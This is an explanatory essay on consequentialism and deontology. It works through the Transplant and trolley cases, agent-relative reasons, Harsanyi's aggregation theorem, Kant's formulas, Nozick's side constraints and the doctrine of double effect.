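# Consequentialism, Deontology and the Positions Between Them

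## What do consequentialists and deontologists disagree about?

Consequentialism and deontology are two families of theories about right and wrong action. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Deontologists hold that other things also matter, and that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Most deontologists add that people are sometimes permitted to do less good than they could. Virtue ethics, by contrast, is primarily about what kind of person to be.

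Philosophers often use a case called Transplant to separate consequentialists from deontologists. In Thomson's version, from *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a brilliant surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone to whom Thomson had put the case said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

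The case is a fair test only if no other consequences affect the choice, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* specifies that the five will recover, the source of the organs will stay secret, the surgeon will escape punishment, and the surgeon is very confident of all this. Classical utilitarians then seem committed to saying that the surgeon would do wrong by *not* operating, because five people would live instead of one and each life counts the same. Deontologists reply that the benefit to the others does not make it permissible to kill a man who has refused.

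Deontologists can care about how many people are helped. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared killing someone for "spare parts" with a shortage of medicine, in which one patient needs the whole supply of a drug and five others need a fifth of it each. She thought we should give the drug to the five, with regret. As Kamm (2024) puts it in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, nonconsequentialists deny that producing the greater good is always right, but they can agree that consequences matter. They disagree with consequentialists about whether the value of the outcome alone determines what is right.

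### Act-consequentialism and classical utilitarianism

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) divides this view into two parts: a principle that ranks whole states of affairs impersonally from best to worst, and a requirement that each person always produce the highest-ranked state of affairs they can.

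If two acts tie for best, both are right, and the theory gives people a choice only when there is such a tie. (Some definitions are looser. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, writes that a permissible act has *better* consequences than any alternative, which taken literally would make every tied option impermissible.) Scheffler points out that the outcome includes the act itself, so an act-consequentialist can count a lie or a killing as bad in itself, and not just because it causes bad things later.

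Nothing in the definition fixes which outcomes are good. Someone who thought that the best world was the one with the most goats in Texas could be an act-consequentialist. Classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is much more specific, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates eleven claims within it. Besides the basic claim that only consequences matter to rightness, classical utilitarians held that:

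- what matters about consequences is their value;
- pleasure and pain are the only things that give them value;
- the value of an outcome is a function of the values of its parts;
- the total counts, and not the average per person;
- everyone who can feel pleasure or pain is included;
- equal benefits count equally, whoever gets them;
- the ranking of outcomes is the same from the agent's point of view as from an observer's;
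- only the best will do, so that a merely satisfactory result is not enough;
- the consequences in question are those of the act itself, and not those of a rule or motive behind it;
- they are the consequences that actually follow, and not those that someone expected.

Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can give up one and keep another. G. E. Moore, for example, counted beauty and knowledge as good in addition to pleasure. A philosopher can also deny that equal benefits count equally no matter who receives them. If one policy leaves Ann with a well-being of 10 and Bob with 2, while another leaves both with 5, the totals are 12 and 10, so a classical utilitarian must prefer the first. John Rawls objected that the equal split is fairer. David Cummiskey's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes how prioritarians can agree with Rawls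 by giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and then requiring whatever ranks best on that weighted scale. Prioritarians are therefore still consequentialists, though not classical utilitarians.

Many familiar objections to utilitarianism apply to only one of the eleven claims. The Transplant case is harder to answer, because five survivors will normally count as a better outcome than one, whether we measure outcomes by pleasure, satisfied preferences or a longer list of goods, and whether or not we favour the worse off.

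### Constraints, special obligations and options

In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling group the distinctive parts of deontology under three headings, one of which is constraints. A *constraint* prohibits a kind of act, such as killing the innocent or torture, even in some cases where the act would have the best outcome. Deontologists disagree about how strict constraints are. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and he argued that it is wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, took duties such as keeping promises and not harming others to be pro tanto, meaning that they always count but other duties can outweigh them.

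A *special obligation* is a duty we have to particular people because of some tie to them. If I have promised to help Jane and cannot also help John, I ought to help Jane even if John would benefit more. Parents have such obligations to their children, and friends to each other. The constraint against torture is different because it protects strangers just as much as people we have ties to.

An *option* is a permission to do something other than what would have the best outcome. Given how much suffering there is and how unequal wealth is, producing the best outcome would require great sacrifices from anyone above a minimal standard of living. Many deontologists think that the duty to help others ends at some point, though they find it hard to say where. Sacrifices beyond that point are supererogatory, meaning admirable but not required. Act-consequentialists deny that any act is supererogatory,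 because they hold that duty always requires producing the best available outcome.

### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Many philosophers describe the same contrast in terms of reasons. An agent-neutral reason gives everyone the same aim, while an agent-relative reason gives a person an aim that refers to that person. In an example from Thomas Nagel that Kagan reports, everyone has some reason to want my bad headache to end. My ambition to be an excellent pianist gives me a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether I do.

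Consequentialists are usually understood to recognise only agent-neutral moral reasons. On this view, I should do what leads to the most good overall, whoever produces it, even if that means producing less good myself. McNaughton and Rawling illustrate this with a numerical case. Suppose that I can directly produce either ten units of good or five. If I produce ten, you will produce none; if I produce five, you will produce six. I should produce five, because the total is then eleven instead of ten.

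Variants of Transplant suggest that a constraint against killing gives each person the aim of not killing, rather than the aim of making killings as rare as possible. Suppose a consequentialist tries to get the intuitive verdict by ranking one killing as worse than five deaths from disease. The surgeon should then leave the young man alone. But now suppose the five are dying because other people tried to murder them. If the surgeon does nothing, there will be five killings, and if the surgeon operates, there will be one. Operating would then be the better choice by this ranking, but most people still think it wrong.

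Thomson imagined that the surgeon had poisoned the five patients, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. The surgeon will have murdered five people if they die, but would kill only one by operating to save them. Thomson still thought that the surgeon must not operate. If she is right, the constraint applies to what the surgeon would be doing now, and cannot be the aim of keeping one's own lifetime total of killings low. Thomson found it puzzling that the present tense should matter so much.

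According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, philosophers have drawn the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons in three main ways, which are incompatible with one another. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* argues that agent-relative reasons do not define deontology. It seems safer to treat agent-relativity as a common feature of deontological theories than as their definition.

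### The four combinations

Constraints and options are separate departures from act-consequentialism, and they address two complaints that Kagan distinguishes. Constraints address the complaint that consequentialism permits too much, by allowing us to sacrifice some people for others, and options address the complaint that it demands too much of the agent. Someone could accept both complaints, only one of them, or neither, which gives four possible positions, shown here with their verdicts on Transplant and on a well-off person who could always do more good by giving more away.

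| | No options | Options |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraints** | *Act-consequentialism.* The surgeon must operate. The donor must keep giving for as long as it does more good. | *Hybrid views.* The surgeon may operate, and must unless the personal cost is too high. The donor may stop earlier. |
| **Constraints** | *Doing the most good by permissible means.* The surgeon must not operate. The donor must keep giving. | *Common-sense deontology.* The surgeon must not operate. The donor may stop earlier. |

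Scheffler developed the hybrid position, and knew of no earlier discussion of it. On a hybrid view, it is always permissible to produce the best outcome, but not always obligatory. Kagan and Scheffler both mention the opposite mixture, in the lower left, which has constraints but no options. Neither defends it. "No options" here means that people may forgo the best outcome only when a forbidden act is the only way to achieve it. Anyone who accepts a constraint must accept that exception.

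Ross is hard to place. He accepted constraints but also a general duty to promote the good. Unless something limits that duty, he may belong in the lower left rather than with common sense.

The grid sorts theories by their verdicts, but two theories can reach the same verdicts for quite different reasons. Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Such rules would probably include one against killing the innocent and others that leave people time for their families, so their verdicts would be much like those of common-sense deontology. But the rules get their authority from the good they do. McNaughton and Rawling think the real difference is that deontologists give some agent-relative considerations weight in their own right.

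### Actual and expected consequences

The definition of act-consequentialism leaves open whether "outcome" means what will actually happen or what the agent has reason to expect. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine rightness, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that she deserves no blame, since she could not have foreseen the crash. Others think that conclusion is absurd and judge acts by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

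Donald Regan devised a case in which judging acts by their actual consequences conflicts with judging them by their expected value. One act is sure to produce 9 units of good. Another has an even chance of producing 0 or 10, so its expected value is 5. Unknown to the agent, the gamble would produce 10, so it is right by actual consequences even though the safe act is right by expected value. McNaughton and Rawling keep both standards but use a different word for each. They call the gamble "right" but say the agent "ought" to choose the safe act, which means the agent ought to do something that is, unknown to the agent, wrong. That sounds odd, but it separates two questions that people often confuse, namely which act was best and which choice made sense at the time.

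Consequentialists who use expected value must also decide whose expectations count. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he did not look at it properly. He did not foresee that they would fall ill, but he easily could have. His act is wrong if foreseeable consequences matter, but not if only foreseen ones do. In Transplant, the surgeon knows what will happen, so all these versions of consequentialism give the same answer.

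### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A common objection to utilitarianism is that nobody could calculate all the effects of every act. Most consequentialists answer that they are offering a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right), not a decision procedure (how people should decide what to do). Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people must consciously aim at the general happiness whenever they act. Cummiskey draws a comparison with tennis, where the aim is to win, but the best way to win is to be absorbed in the game and rely on good habits. Likewise, people who keep their promises without calculating will usually do more good than people who calculate in each case.

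An act-consequentialist can approve of the habit of keeping promises without accepting rule-consequentialism. Suppose Carol keeps a promise out of this habit when breaking it would do slightly more good. The act-consequentialist must still say that she acted wrongly, but a rule-consequentialist can say that she acted rightly, since the best rules required her to keep it.

The best decision procedure might leave consequentialism out altogether. Cummiskey imagines a gas that would turn everyone into a reliable deontologist, and supposes that people would then do more good than before. If so, consequentialists ought to release it. Some deontologists object that a moral theory is supposed to guide action, and that a standard fails to do so if following it means getting everyone to abandon it. Cummiskey answers that whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people would do well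 to believe it. That seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it has less force against someone who thinks that a morality must be one people can knowingly live by.

The distinction does not resolve the disagreement about Transplant either. Consequentialists have excellent reasons to want surgeons who would never consider killing a patient for organs. But their criterion still implies that operating would be right in the case as described.

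### What the word "consequentialism" covers

Elizabeth Anscombe coined the term "consequentialism" in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), and she meant something narrower and more hostile by it than present-day writers do. She thought Sidgwick had erased the difference, for questions of responsibility, between what a person intends and what a person merely foresees. She also thought that every English academic moral philosopher since him had left no room for the idea that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences. She included Ross, whom most philosophers now call a deontologist, because he allowed that a large enough national interest could outweigh the wrong of getting an innocent person condemned. The word has since become a general label for theories in which only consequences matter, including those that count other things besides happiness as good.

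Philosophers still dispute which theories count as consequentialist. Some, including McNaughton and Rawling, have reserved the word for agent-neutral theories. Others, such as John Broome and John Skorupski, do not require neutrality, so the word also covers theories on which the surgeon may rank an outcome lower because it contains a killing *by the surgeon*. Someone who refuses to operate for that reason has given up consequentialism in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense has given up only agent-neutrality, one of the eleven claims in classical utilitarianism.

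## Why think that only outcomes make acts right or wrong?

An argument for act-consequentialism may support its ranking of outcomes without supporting its requirement to produce the best one. A deontologist could agree that more total happiness always makes the world better and still say that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate. We therefore have to check whether each argument supports the requirement as well as the ranking.

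One quick argument starts from the fact that nobody can change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the intuition that worrying about the past is like crying over spilled milk, so the right act must be whatever makes the world best from now on. But the conclusion does not follow. If I borrowed Jane's bicycle yesterday, I can't change that now, but the loan may still be why I should return it to her rather than give it to someone who would enjoy it more.

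### Can it be right to prefer a worse state of affairs?

Philippa Foot rejected consequentialism but found it hard to shake off. She traced its appeal to the thought that nobody can be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. To get from that thought to act-consequentialism, we need two further premises:

1. We can rank the states of affairs that our available acts would lead to, counting each act as part of the state it leads to.
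2. It is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one.
3. Someone who chooses an act prefers the state of affairs that includes it.

It follows that it is never right to choose an act when an alternative would lead to a better state of affairs. If this argument is sound, it establishes the requirement to maximize, but it leaves open which states of affairs are better.

As Scheffler (1985) explains in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Foot denied that we can rank states of affairs in this unrestricted way. She held that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence. A benevolent rescuer who can ride out to save either a small group or a large one, for example, would save the large one. But justice is a virtue too, and its rules about rights and truth-telling limit what we may do out of benevolence. When justice forbids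 an act, Foot argued, we can no longer ask whether the act and its results would together make a better state of affairs than refusing. On her view, then, the surgeon who refuses to operate is not choosing a worse state of affairs.

In the first version of her paper, Foot wrote that "good state of affairs" has no meaning in such cases. She dropped that sentence from the second version, but still held that people who have not accepted a consequentialist theory have no reason to believe in better and worse states of affairs in the consequentialist's sense. She suggested that we get used to there being "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs, and pointed out that Aristotle's moral philosophy did without the idea.

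Scheffler doubts that the idea is so foreign to ordinary moral thought, and his two reasons seem strong. People who are not consequentialists often say that they face a dilemma because violating someone's rights would produce better results than respecting them, and we understand what they mean. It would also be hard to explain why the consequentialist's question troubled Foot if it made no sense to the rest of us.

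Deontologists have a less drastic reply, because "prefer" can mean either *wish for* or *choose*. A referee may think a home win would be better, since it would make far more spectators happy, and still be wrong to award the home team an undeserved penalty. Plausibly, we should not wish for worse outcomes. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that we may never choose an act that leads to a worse outcome, which deontologists deny.

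### Who has the burden of proof?

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan challenges deontologists to justify their view. He starts from a premise that almost everyone accepts, that there is always some reason to promote the good. Without such a reason, it would be hard to explain why I must pull a drowning child out of a pond when I would only get my shoes wet. Options permit people to act against this reason, and constraints sometimes require them to, so anyone who believes in either must explain what limits or defeats it. Kagan argues that the available explanations fail. If he is right, nothing limits or defeats the reason to promote the good, and we must always do what is best.

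J. J. C. Smart puts a similar challenge more bluntly in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He thinks deontologists must answer a charge of heartlessness, since they appear to prefer following a rule to preventing avoidable suffering.

Kagan's conclusion depends on every explanation failing, not just on who has the burden of proof. It is also unclear that deontologists have that burden. Nearly everyone accepts that there is a reason not to kill people and a reason to help them. Consequentialists say that killing is bad because of the harm it does, so the reason not to kill is the same as the reason to help. Deontologists think that this leaves something out. Each side must therefore explain how the two reasons are related. But consequentialists can fairly claim that their explanation is simpler, and critics add that deontologists cannot say at what point a constraint can be overridden.

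The challenge seems harder to meet for options. It seems that I ought to help a stranger unless my own interests outweigh the reason to help, in which case I ought not to. A defender of options has to explain how the burden on me can make *both* choices permissible.

### Sidgwick's self-evident principles

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick argued from moral principles he found self-evident on careful reflection, rather than from a burden of proof. Two of these principles together support impartial benevolence. The first is that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. The second is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at a particular part of it. He concluded that each of us must regard another person's good as much as our own, except when the other person's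 good is smaller, or harder to know or to achieve. If I can gain 3 units of good for myself or 5 for a stranger, I should choose the 5.

This argument does conclude that we have a duty to aim at the general good. But we could have other duties too, so Sidgwick also had to show that the other rules of common-sense morality are not self-evident. He set four tests for a self-evident principle: its terms must be clear, it must survive reflection, it must be consistent with other such principles, and experts must agree on it. He thought familiar rules failed these tests. Most people agree that we should keep promises, for example, but they stop agreeing when we ask whether a promise still binds after circumstances have changed, or when the other person accidentally misled us into making it. Sidgwick thought only an appeal to the general good could settle such cases.

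That is a serious objection to anyone who treats promise-keeping as an exact rule. It has less force against Ross, who holds that promises create pro tanto duties. Other duties can outweigh these, so Ross does not need a complete list of exceptions. He could also accept Sidgwick's duty to aim at the general good as one pro tanto duty among several.

Sidgwick himself recognised a different limit, which is that an egoist does not contradict himself by ignoring everyone else if he says only "I ought to pursue my own happiness" and never claims that this happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Sidgwick also took for granted that we find the general good by adding up the good of individuals.

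### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in 1955. His theorem concerns *prospects*, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social or moral ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also strictly prefers it, it is better overall. (Economists call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle.)

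The axioms are, roughly, that we can compare any two prospects; that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C; that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better; and that a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking for a gain. Anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximizing expected utility, on a scale we can construct from that person's choices between gambles.

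Given the three premises, we can represent the overall value of an outcome *x* as a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*V*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with every weight *a* positive.

To see where the addition comes from, suppose that Ann and Bob may each get a week's holiday, a day off or nothing. Let the holiday have utility 1 for each and nothing have utility 0. Ann is indifferent between a day off and a 60% chance of the holiday, so her utility for a day off is 0.6. Bob is indifferent between a day off and a 30% chance of the holiday, so his is 0.3. On the moral scale, let holidays for both count as 1 and nothing for both as 0, and suppose that a holiday for one and nothing for the other counts as 0.5, whoever gets the holiday. How good is a day off for both?

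Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob get a day off. Under the *together* plan, both get one on heads and neither does on tails. Under the *separate* plan, only Ann gets one on heads and only Bob does on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of a day off under either plan, so both are indifferent between the plans, and by the Pareto principle the plans are equally good.

Ann finds a day off exactly as good as a 60% chance of a holiday, so if Bob gets nothing either way, the two are equally good overall by the Pareto principle. A day off for Ann alone is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a day off for Bob alone is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The separate plan gives an even chance of each, so it is worth 0.225. The together plan must also be worth 0.225, and since it has an even chance of yielding 0, a day off for both must be worth 0.45, which is the weighted sum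 (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.3).

A holiday for Ann alone is worth 0.5, so it is better than a day off for each of them. But this ranking depends on the weights, which the theorem does not fix. If Ann's weight were 0.4 and Bob's 0.6, Ann's holiday would be worth 0.40 and the two days off 0.42. For this reason, Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem supports at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that we can compare well-being between people, and add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

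### Fairness and the premises of the theorem

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the premise about the social ranking leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally badly, and getting it has utility 1 for either of them. If we give it to Ann, the sum is 1 + 0. If we toss a coin, the sum of expected utilities is 0.5 + 0.5. The two policies come out equally good, but many people think tossing the coin is better because it gives Bob a chance.

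Harsanyi's defenders can reply that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. Getting a kidney in a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, and once we include the difference, the axioms allow us to prefer tossing the coin. This reply saves the axioms but creates a problem for the proof. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the proof requires us to be able to recombine individual outcomes freely. We cannot put "Ann wins the kidney in a fair draw" into a prospect in which Ann was certain to get it.

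The Pareto principle is also open to doubt. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each have 4.9 units of well-being, or can let a coin decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. If they care only about their own expected well-being, both will favour the coin, which gives each an expected 5. An egalitarian may still think the coin toss is worse, because one of them is certain to end up with nothing. People can also agree for bad reasons. If Ann and Bob both want to bet their savings against each other because each is sure of winning, at least one is mistaken, and their agreement is weak evidence that the bet is a good idea.

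### The impartial observer and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi (1975) restates another of his arguments in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a reply to John Rawls. A rich man who prefers capitalism because it keeps him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he must choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If he also maximizes expected utility, he will choose the society with the highest average utility, which is also the one with the highest total if the population is fixed.

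In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but he did not let them assume equal chances, because they would have no evidence for any probabilities. He thought they should use the *maximin* rule, choosing the arrangement whose worst position is best. Suppose that three people would have utilities of 9, 6 and 3 in one society and 5 each in another. Harsanyi's observer chooses the first, with an average of 6, and someone using maximin chooses the second. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* recounts Rawls's further complaint that utilitarians neglect the separateness of persons by extending one person's principle of choice to a whole society.

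Harsanyi replied that maximin is a terrible rule. Someone in New York who follows it must turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious, badly paid one at home because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. In his moral example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argued that, by Rawls's standard, the drug should go to the cancer patient. But Rawls had said in 1974 that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society and not to small-scale decisions such as a doctor's, which weakens the medical example.

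The case of the two jobs shows that maximin is a bad general rule for choosing under uncertainty, but not that people behind the veil should assume equal chances and maximize expected utility. Lara Buchak has proposed giving extra weight to worse positions without giving all the weight to the worst one. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* rejects Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption and objects that her proposal still relies on it. Harsanyi suggested that we could instead read the assumption as a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. That seems the better defence, but it makes the argument depend on a moral premise as well as rationality.

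### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorems don't show that these are the same quantity. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Bob each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility is higher when they share equally, so a ranking by total utility would be prioritarian, not utilitarian.

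Harsanyi could close the gap by assuming that a prospect is better for someone whenever it gives them more expected well-being. But then a fair double-or-nothing gamble with all of a person's well-being would be just as good for them as keeping a moderately good life, which is hard to believe.

Greaves offers a different defence of Harsanyi, arguing that "well-being" never had a precise enough meaning for the objection to apply. We may know that one life is better than another even if there is no fact about whether the difference is twice as large as some other difference, just as "twice the size" might refer to a box's height or volume. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to make the word precise. This defence is persuasive only if no other measure of well-being is better justified. Some philosophers think that we can directly compare changes in a person's life, such as the step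 from poor to average health with the step from average to excellent. If these comparisons make sense without any reference to risk, Sen and Weymark's question is a real one. Even then, the theorem would tie the ranking of distributions to people's attitudes to risk, a surprising and important result.

### From the better outcome to the required act

Neither of Harsanyi's theorems includes a premise about what anyone must do. Greaves separates the utilitarian account of how good an outcome is from the claim that we ought to produce the best one, and the theorems concern only the account of goodness. To conclude that the surgeon must operate, we also need something like Foot's thought, Kagan's argument or Sidgwick's principle.

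Scheffler suggests that a general idea of rationality makes this step so tempting. If we accept a goal as desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. We constantly reason this way about money and travel as well as morality, so consequentialists are not begging the question when they appeal to this idea. But the principle applies only when other things are equal. A chess player who wants to win can rationally refuse to cheat by moving a piece while the opponent is looking away. A deontologist can say that the surgeon's choice is similar, but still has to explain what makes other things unequal there.

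Harsanyi did not think that people must always do what is best. He agreed with Rawls that classical utilitarians set the line between right and wrong at "an absurdly high level of moral perfection". He thought they overlooked how much people value freedom from burdensome obligations. Most people would prefer to live under a more relaxed moral code, even if it made them somewhat less prosperous, so such a code might produce more utility on average. On this version of utilitarianism, a person who does less than the best may be doing nothing wrong.

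## Why think that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good?

Deontologists have to explain why saving five lives does not justify what the surgeon does in Transplant. Immanuel Kant looked for the explanation in a test of the principles we act on. John Rawls and Robert Nozick started from the fact that each person has a separate life. Later philosophers have used imaginary rescues to work out more exactly which acts a constraint forbids.

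### Kant's two formulas and the false promise

Kant thought that our duties follow from a single principle, the Categorical Imperative, which he stated in several ways. According to the formula of universal law, we should act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the policy behind an act, including its purpose. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant applied this test to a man who needs to borrow money but knows he cannot repay it. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will."

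To apply the test, we imagine that everyone in need acts on this maxim as reliably as if it were a law of nature. Nobody would then believe such promises, so nobody would lend money because of one. The man cannot consistently will both that he gets money by a false promise and that everyone else does the same. Kant's objection is that the man relies on other people's honesty while making an exception for himself. It does not depend on whether one lie would destroy trust, or whether a world without promises would be unhappy.

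The test's result depends on how we describe the maxim. If the man's policy is to deceive only lenders called Horace on the last Friday in May, everyone could adopt it and promises would survive. Kantians can reply that a maxim must include only what motivates him, and he does not care what the lender is called. But the test also seems to condemn harmless policies, such as shopping on Tuesday evenings because the supermarket is empty then. In Transplant, the test seems to give the right answer for the wrong reason. If all surgeons killed healthy patients for their organs, people would stop coming for check-ups and the policy would defeat itself, but that is hardly why killing the young man is wrong.

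The formula of humanity seems closer to the point. Under this formula, we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, merely as a means, but always as an end in itself. The word "merely" matters because an honest borrower also uses the lender as a means, but he lets her decide whether to make the loan. The man who makes a false promise gets her to hand over money by hiding what he is doing, so she has no chance to agree to it. In Transplant, the young man has a chance to agree and refuses, but the surgeon would use his body anyway.

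Kant thought that people have *dignity*, a value beyond any price, because they can reason and govern their own conduct. The encyclopedia article *Deontology* explains why we should not try to maximize this value. The value of human life gives us reason to respect the people who exist, not to make the population as large as possible. This blocks the argument that operating is right because it would leave more dignity in the world, but a consequentialist can still ask why respect for the five does not require saving them.

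### Separate persons and Nozick's side constraints

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If I put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, I suffer the pain and I get the benefit. If Ann has to suffer for an hour so that Bob can avoid a month of toothache, nothing makes up for her loss. Utilitarians treat the two cases alike because the total harm and benefit are the same.

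Nozick used the same thought to defend individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he held that people have these rights before there is any government or social contract, so the rights limit what both governments and individuals may do. He called these limits *side constraints*. For example, if Ann wants to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a side constraint against trespassing rules out routes through other people's gardens, however much time they would save and whatever her goal is. Nozick contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would make respect for rights one more thing to maximize.

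The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains such rights by contrasting people with a hammer, which exists only for others to use. People have their own lives to live, and no one else naturally has a claim over them. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, Nozick concluded that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others".

This argument risks proving too much. The five patients are separate people too, and each will lose everything. If we cannot add up losses to different people, then five deaths are no worse than one, and a lifeguard has no reason to swim towards the larger group. John Taurek accepted that numbers do not count in this way, but few deontologists follow him. Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The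 separateness of persons may well give each of us some protection against being sacrificed for others, without making that protection complete. To derive a constraint from separateness, we need to say which ways of treating people fail to respect them.

### Trolley, Fat Man and Loop

A ban on killing one person to save five would be simple, but most people do not accept it. The cases that philosophers use to find a better rule come mainly from Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson:

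- *Trolley (driver).* A trolley's brakes fail, and there are five workmen on the track ahead. The driver can steer onto a side track, where the trolley will kill one workman.
- *Trolley (bystander).* The driver has fainted, but a passer-by can throw a switch and turn the trolley onto the one.
- *Fat Man.* There is no side track. Someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a very heavy man into its path, which will kill him.
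- *Loop.* A bystander can turn the trolley, but the side track curves back to the main line. The trolley would still reach the five if it did not hit one large workman, whose body will stop it.
- *Gas.* A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move.

Everyone Thomson asked thought the driver may turn the trolley and the person on the bridge must not push the man. In 1985 she herself thought the bystander may also turn the trolley, even in the Loop case, but that the hospital must not make the gas.

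### Agent-centred and patient-centred accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of theories of constraints. Agent-centred theories concern what each of us intends or does, while patient-centred theories start from the rights of the person who would suffer.

One agent-centred theory relies on the *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In a traditional version, we may cause a bad effect only if four conditions hold:

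1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. We intend the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not our means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, may satisfy these conditions, but one who kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender does not. The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid intentionally killing the innocent, while some secular versions say only that intended harm is harder to justify. A writer in the New Statesman (2025) explains in this way why we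 may turn the trolley: we do not intend the death of the person on the side track.

Another agent-centred theory relies on the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, according to which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot used this difference to explain why the driver may steer onto the side track. The driver will kill someone either way, and killing one is better than killing five, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die. Thomson invented the bystander as a counterexample, because the bystander will kill no one by leaving the switch alone. Some agent-centred theorists reply that redirecting an existing threat is not the kind of killing the constraint forbids.

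Patient-centred theorists often appeal to the *means principle*, people's right not to have their body, labour or talents used for someone's benefit without their consent. To test whether a rescuer is using someone, Thomson suggested imagining that the person vanishes just before the rescuer acts. The surgeon could then save nobody, but the bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley onto an empty track.

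The table gives the verdicts on killing the one.

| Case | Double effect | Doing and allowing | Doing and allowing, with redirection exempt | Means principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley (driver) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trolley (bystander) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fat Man | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transplant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
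| Loop | Disputed | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Gas | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

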